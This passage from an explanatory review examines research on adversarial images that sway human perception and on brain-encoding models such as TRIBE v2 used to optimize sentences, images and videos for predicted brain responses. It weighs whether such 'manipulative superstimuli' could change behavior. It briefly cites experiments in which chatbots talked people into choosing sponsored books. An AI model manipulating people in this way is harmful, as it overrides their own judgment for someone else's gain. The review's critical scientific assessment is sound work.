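How often people agreed with the network also depended on the wrong answers offered. In tests by Dujmović and colleagues, people chose the network's label 50 percent of the time when the other three labels were random, but 28.5 percent of the time when those labels shared a visible feature with the pattern, such as a color or a curve. Chance would give 25 percent. For patterns resembling television static, agreement was no better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues accept that Elsayed and colleagues found a real effect on photographs, but point out that it lowered people's accuracy by less than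 10 percentage points.

Experiment 4 by Veerabadran and colleagues is good evidence against the suspicion that people make educated guesses from obvious features. When ε is 2, the two versions are nearly identical, yet people still respond differently to different questions about them. But people and networks agree only weakly. Across pictures, the correlation between people's bias and that of a network not used to make the alterations was only 0.13 to 0.29. The result also depends on the design, because the bias shows up mainly when people have no better reason to prefer one picture.

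Stronger alterations have had much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks trained to resist adversarial images. Fooling such a network takes a larger change, and people are more likely to notice what the change depicts. At the strongest setting in their main tests, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Alterations of the same size made with an ordinary network had no such effect.

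People saw these pictures for 200 milliseconds, but viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the alterations disrupted recognition, which is further evidence that a very short glance is not essential. The alterations were not subtle, though. Their size limit allows an average change of about 20 levels per color value, ten times the maximum when ε is 2. A picture changed that much may contain recognizable parts of the new animal, in which case naming that animal isn't clearly a mistake. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raises the same problem for a standard set of test images, where people often fail to recognize the original object in altered pictures that fool the best networks.

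Even networks trained to resist alterations don't categorize pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two such networks disagree, and had 60 people choose between the two networks' labels. Each choice matched one network in the pair, so the average score had to be 50 percent, but one of the four networks could have matched people's choices far more often than the others. Instead, their scores ranged from 48.6 to 51.3 percent, while the other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice at least 85 percent of the time.

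These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. To influence people, an algorithm needs to find only some image changes that affect people and the network in the same way, even if the two respond differently to all other changes.

### From a forced choice to "manipulative superstimuli"

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who took part in both the 2018 and the 2023 research, draws a much larger conclusion in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). The essay starts with Twitter, where a primitive algorithm that only rearranges existing posts can keep a person scrolling for hours. Future AI could generate text, sound and video for each person based on their past behavior online. Sohl-Dickstein imagines every website showing each visitor someone they feel instantly attracted to, who tells them to drink Coca-Cola.

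Adversarial images are offered as evidence that such precise control of a neural system is possible. The talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) argues that tiny changes can make an artificial network classify an image as almost anything, and that some of this effect carries over to people. It concludes that people should worry more about "manipulative superstimuli", artificial sights and sounds that provoke stronger reactions than anything people normally encounter. Sohl-Dickstein showed the audience two altered pictures and estimated that about 50 percent more hands went up for the predicted one. That would mean about 60 percent chose it, much more than the 52 percent in the published experiment with alterations of the same strength.

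The experiments support the claim that some of the effect carries over, but they fall far short of showing that altered images can control behavior. The participants had to choose, had no reason to prefer either picture and lost nothing by choosing wrongly. In ordinary life, people can decline to choose, and they usually have other information. Suppose a million shoppers choose between two products, and an altered photo shifts the choices of indifferent shoppers by 2 percentage points. If all of them are indifferent, 20,000 choices change. If 95 percent already have a firm preference, only 1,000 change. Veerabadran and colleagues reasonably point out that a weak effect could still matter if someone applied it automatically to very many people.

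Looking slightly more like a cat is also very different from seeming trustworthy or desirable. Elsayed and colleagues worried that someone might alter a politician's photo to make them seem less trustworthy, but neither they nor Veerabadran and colleagues tested this. An attacker would need a model that predicts how trustworthy someone looks as well as these networks recognize cats, and the alteration would have to work on people as well as on the model.

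Changing how people feel may not change what they do. In *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) edited pictures to make them less emotionally intense, guided by a model that predicts people's emotional ratings. The edits were clearly visible and included more clothing and older faces. In a test with 56 people, the best method moved reported emotion toward neutral without making the pictures look worse. But in a social media experiment with 188 people, those who saw the edited pictures spent about as much time in the feed as those who saw the originals. The researchers were trying to reduce use, so the result doesn't rule out that more intense pictures would increase it.

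The superstimulus argument doesn't depend on invisible changes, however. A model that generates a whole video can use a face, a voice and a story, and adapt them to the viewer. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) gives a small example of such tailoring. It adjusted networks to match individual people's earlier choices, and the resulting images guided those people's answers toward the intended category more effectively. But the participants were again judging what an image showed. The experiments in which chatbots talked people into choosing sponsored books are more direct evidence for Sohl-Dickstein's scenario, because they measured decisions about real products.

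It is also unclear whether the effect will grow as models improve. Sohl-Dickstein proposes measuring how a model's influence on a person depends on its size, its training and the amount of data it has about that person. The image experiments provide only hints. In experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, networks trained to resist alterations influenced people far more than ordinary ones, but the most heavily trained version was less effective than a moderately trained one. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other networks and found that how often a network agreed with people was not significantly related to its size, accuracy or resistance to alterations.

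## Images and sentences optimized for a brain response

Elsayed and colleagues used image classifiers as stand-ins for people. An encoding model, which predicts brain activity from an image, sound or text, is a closer stand-in. Researchers can use one to find inputs that raise the predicted activity, then scan new people to check whether those inputs also raise real activity.

This research could support three claims: that a model can predict brain activity, that someone can use the predictions to raise it, and that raised activity makes people act against their own judgment. Only the last would be exploitation, since brain activity can rise without any change in what a person wants or does.

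### How the loop works

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. Participants lie in a scanner while they look at hundreds or thousands of pictures or sentences. The researchers also run this material through an existing AI model and record the model's internal activity as a list of numbers, x₁ to x_n. In the simplest encoding models, the predicted response of a brain area is a weighted sum of those numbers:

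predicted response = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_nx_n

The researchers choose b and the weights so that the predictions match the scans as closely as possible. They can then predict the response to material that nobody has seen in a scanner. To find material with a high predicted response, they either search a large collection or have a generator change an image step by step.

Both methods favor items whose predicted brain response is too high, just as best-of-n sampling favors answers that a reward model scores too highly. A high prediction is therefore weak evidence of a strong response until someone scans new people.

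### Sentences that excite or quiet the language network

Tests of this kind began with animals. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the human language network, a group of areas in the left half of the brain that respond to language. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner. The researchers used these scans and the internal activity of GPT2-XL, an older language model, to build an encoding model, which predicts the network's response to a sentence. On sentences it had not learned from, its predictions correlated at 0.38 with the recorded responses. Noise in the recordings limited the possible correlation to about 0.56.

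The researchers then searched about 1.8 million sentences and kept the 250 with the highest predicted brain responses and the 250 with the lowest. The first group included "Turin loves me not, nor will" and the second "We were sitting on the couch." New participants read these along with ordinary sentences from the original set.

| How the sentences appeared | New participants | High-prediction sentences, compared with ordinary ones | Low-prediction sentences, compared with ordinary ones |
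|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, in mixed order | 3 | 85.7% higher response | 97.5% lower |
| In blocks of one type | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |

The effect went in the same direction in both experiments, which is good evidence that the predictions carry over to new people. The size of the increase is much less certain. The 85.7 percent figure also sounds larger than it is, because it amounts to an increase of 0.27 standard deviations. These figures imply that the average response to an ordinary sentence was only about 0.3 standard deviations above zero.

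In a smaller test, the researchers rewrote random sentences instead of searching for existing ones. This raised the response of two participants by 57 percent, but attempts to lower the response failed, probably because many of the rewritten sentences resembled lists of words.

To find out what the network responded to, Tuckute and colleagues had thousands of other people rate the sentences. Among the ordinary sentences, responses were stronger when a sentence had high surprisal, seemed uncommon or was hard to picture. The strongest of these correlations was −0.41, with how common a sentence seemed. Responses peaked for sentences rated in the middle for grammar and plausibility, and were weaker for fully normal sentences and for near-nonsense. The researchers suggest that a sentence has to resemble language enough to engage the network, and that once it does, the response grows with the effort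 needed to make sense of it.

How exciting people found a sentence was almost uncorrelated with the language network's response to it (−0.03). A writing model rewarded for activity in this network would therefore probably produce odd, slightly broken sentences, much as a model rewarded for reading time would. The experiment shows that researchers can predict and raise activity in the language network. It didn't test whether the sentences changed anyone's behavior, and participants couldn't stop reading or choose something else while in the scanner.

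### Images for the amygdala

An image generator can make something new, which allows more freedom than searching through existing sentences. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) started with random noise and changed it over 2,500 steps to raise the predicted response of one visual area at a time. Images made for an area that responds to faces developed recognizable facial features. In a test on four new people, three of the five target areas responded significantly more to the images made for them than to images made for other areas. But the researchers did not compare the images with photographs, so we can't tell from their results whether generated images produce stronger responses than photographs do.

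*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) compared optimized images with photographs. The 2026 revision describes an experiment on the amygdala, a deep brain structure that plays a large part in emotion. The encoding models, which predict brain responses to images, came from scans of eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. The system converts a photograph into numbers that describe its content, adjusts them to raise the predicted response, and uses an image generator to turn them back into a picture. A second encoding model, which did not guide the optimization, then scores the picture. This makes it less likely that the final images merely exploit one model's errors.

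The researchers began with 65 photographs whose predicted amygdala response was close to zero. When they raised the prediction, most of the pictures turned into human faces with strong expressions, including smiles and open mouths. Lowering it produced mainly buildings and vehicles, with no people.

Six new participants then looked at five sets of 65 images in a scanner: the neutral photographs, the two generated sets, and the photographs with the highest and the lowest predictions out of 72,000.

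| Comparison | Amygdala response | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked photographs and neutral photographs | Higher for the highest-ranked | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Images generated to raise the response and neutral photographs | Higher for the generated images | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Images generated to raise the response and highest-ranked photographs | No significant difference | 0.87 |
| Lowest-ranked photographs and neutral photographs | Lower for the lowest-ranked | 0.002 |
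| Images generated to lower the response and neutral photographs | No significant difference | 0.088 |

The amygdala clearly responded more strongly to the generated images than to the photographs they started from. But the generated images did no better than other existing photographs. If anything, those photographs did slightly better, since the same test separated them more sharply from the neutral set.

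This matters for Sohl-Dickstein's argument about superstimuli, because an optimized image counts as a superstimulus only if it provokes a stronger response than the best natural images. In this experiment, optimization led to emotional faces, which advertisers have long used.

The null result doesn't rule out superstimuli. The experiment found no sign of a difference between the two sets of images (p = 0.87), but that doesn't show they are equally powerful. The statistical test compared images after averaging over the six participants, so it gives little information about how much other people would vary. The researchers also stopped each run once it reached 95 percent of the largest predicted change, because later images looked too much alike. They made one set of images for everyone, using an average of eight people's encoding models. Chen and colleagues suggest that models of individual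 participants might do better, and cite their own earlier finding that personalized images produced stronger responses in some visual areas.

Even if the generated images had beaten the photographs, that would not mean they beat everything people encounter, because the photographs show everyday scenes. The participants also only had to watch a central dot and press a button when an image repeated, so their responses can't show whether the faces made them want, buy or believe anything.

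*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to video. The system writes prompts for two-second videos, keeps the prompts whose videos have the highest predicted brain response, and recombines them over many rounds. The best videos had predicted responses comparable to or higher than those of videos neuroscientists use to activate the same brain areas. But these predictions came from the same encoding model that guided the search, and Tang and colleagues did not scan anyone to check them.

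### TRIBE v2 and the tools built on it

In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, an encoding model that covers video, sound and language together. *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents it as a way for neuroscientists and clinical researchers to test theories without scanning people for every experiment. The model's license prohibits commercial use.

TRIBE v2 combines the internal activity of three existing AI models, one each for video, audio and text, and predicts the brain's response for every second of a recording. Meta trained it on scans of 25 people and tested it on 695 others, according to *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026). Most of the more than 700 volunteers mentioned in the announcement therefore served only to test the model. In the dataset with the clearest scans, its predictions had a correlation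 of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of the median participant's own scan.

This is strong evidence that a model can predict the average response of people who were not in its training data. Its accuracy scores were two to three times lower for structures beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer. d'Ascoli and colleagues also describe a more basic limitation, which is that the model treats the brain as a passive observer and does not model behavior.

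Some developers nevertheless offer TRIBE v2 as a predictor of attention. *See what your audience feels* promises to identify the seconds when viewers lose interest and measure whether a video's opening will "stop the scroll". *Ad Brain Scorer* scores advertisements for emotional engagement and visual attention. *How I turned Meta AI's brain scanner model into a free SEO tool* describes a program that does best-of-n sampling with predicted brain activity as the reward. A language model writes 10 to 20 titles for a web page, and TRIBE v2 ranks them by predicted clicks.

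TRIBE v2 predicts only brain activity, so the link to clicks in that ranking is the developer's interpretation. Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, a technical guide to the model, explains that the standard software first turns written text into synthetic speech. If the program works this way, it ranks titles by the predicted response to hearing them, which is a poor match for web search, where people see titles in a list.

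NeuroPeer's *Technical Manifesto* is more open about the gap, stating that its marketing scores are its own interpretation and do not come from Meta's paper. It does not guarantee results. Its "Hook Score" is supposed to measure activity in the nucleus accumbens, a reward-related structure, during the first three seconds of a video. But the calculation it describes starts from 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex, and the nucleus accumbens lies beneath the cortex, so it is unclear what the score measures.

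Attention also depends on where things are, and TRIBE v2's predictions contain little of that information. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, tested the model with flickering patterns on the left or right of the screen. In people, each side activates the visual cortex of the opposite half of the brain. The model's predictions showed no such difference, probably because it averages its video features over the whole picture. The predictions did respond strongly to motion in the expected area, which occupies 0.42 percent of the cortex but contained 22 percent of the most motion-sensitive points. An advertiser might therefore be able to use a tool based on these predictions to detect that a video has become livelier, but not to find which part of the picture draws the eye.

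### A test on YouTube replays

In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Sahu and Pandey (July 2026) tested whether predicted brain activity rises at the moments people replay in YouTube videos. They say they used TRIBE, which won a brain-prediction competition in 2025, but the files they name belong to its successor, TRIBE v2. The test therefore seems to apply to the newer model.

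They used the first minute of 48 videos and compared the predictions with YouTube's graph of the most replayed moments. For each second, they reduced the predictions P₁ to P_V at the V points on the cortex to one number:

overall activity = √((P₁² + P₂² + … + P_V²) / V)

Squaring makes a strong decrease count as much as a strong increase. A moment's position in the video could distort the comparison, because people often replay openings and predicted activity tends to fall as a clip goes on. The researchers therefore removed the smooth trend over time from both measures and correlated what was left.

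These partial correlations averaged 0.058, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. The average was also not significantly higher than the 0.040 for the loudness of the soundtrack, which takes no brain model to measure. Looking at particular areas of the cortex, including some associated with value and emotion, did not improve the result.

One of their checks shows how easily a company could get a more impressive number. The researchers trained a second model to predict replays from the predicted brain activity, and it reached a correlation of 0.47 on videos it had not seen. But a forecast that ignored the brain predictions and gave every video the same average replay curve did equally well. With a stricter correction for position, the correlation fell to 0.14, and the model's forecast for one video fitted other videos just as well.

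Sahu and Pandey suspect that averaging causes the problem. An encoding model learns the typical response, which may remove the variation across people and moments that correlates with behavior.

The test used only 48 videos, and 17 of them were music. It can rule out a correlation above about 0.14 but not a weaker one, which might still be useful to a platform with billions of views. All the videos were already popular, which makes it harder to detect whether predicted activity separates hits from failures. The predictions also left out the nucleus accumbens. Replays are an imperfect measure of interest, since people also go back because they missed something. The result is a reason not to sell these predictions as a guide to which moments people will replay, but it doesn't show that brain activity is unrelated to attention.

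### Whether raised activity changes behavior

Measured brain activity has a better record than predicted activity. Sahu and Pandey review earlier research in which recordings of reward-related brain areas in small groups helped forecast which songs became popular and which crowdfunding projects succeeded. NeuroPeer cites similar research to support its scores, but those researchers scanned real people. Such forecasts also rely on correlations. A good song may both excite the nucleus accumbens and sell well, but that doesn't mean anything that excites the nucleus accumbens will sell.

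*From Seeing to Remembering*, a November 2026 project by Dang, He and colleagues, comes closer to changing what people do. It used TRIBE v2 to make generated videos more memorable. A language model rewrites the prompt for a five-second video over 20 rounds, guided by a memorability score based on predicted activity in 200 areas of the cortex. On 297 existing videos, this score correlated at 0.64 with how well people had remembered them. Dang and colleagues report that a user study also supported an improvement in memory for the generated videos.

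The researchers fitted the score to what people actually remembered, and activity in some brain areas lowers the score, so the result doesn't show that raising brain activity improves memory. People may also be glad to remember a video, especially if it teaches them something.

The table shows which of the three claims each study supports.

| Study | Activity can be predicted | Activity can be raised | Raised activity changes behavior against people's judgment |
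|---|---|---|---|
| Tuckute and colleagues | Yes, in new people | Yes, in new people | Not tested |
| Shinkle and Lescroart | Yes | Yes, compared with images made for other areas | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, in new people | Yes, but not above the best photographs | Not tested |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes, for existing scans | Only in the model's predictions | Not tested |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues | Yes, in new people | Not tested | Not tested |
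| Sahu and Pandey | Yes, for existing scans | Not tested | Not tested; predicted activity did not track replays |
| Dang and colleagues | Relied on TRIBE v2 | Not tested in a scanner | Not tested; memory reportedly improved |

Researchers could test the last claim by showing people ordinary and optimized versions of the same material and letting them leave at any time. They would need to record brain activity and behavior, and later ask people whether they were glad to have watched, clicked or bought.
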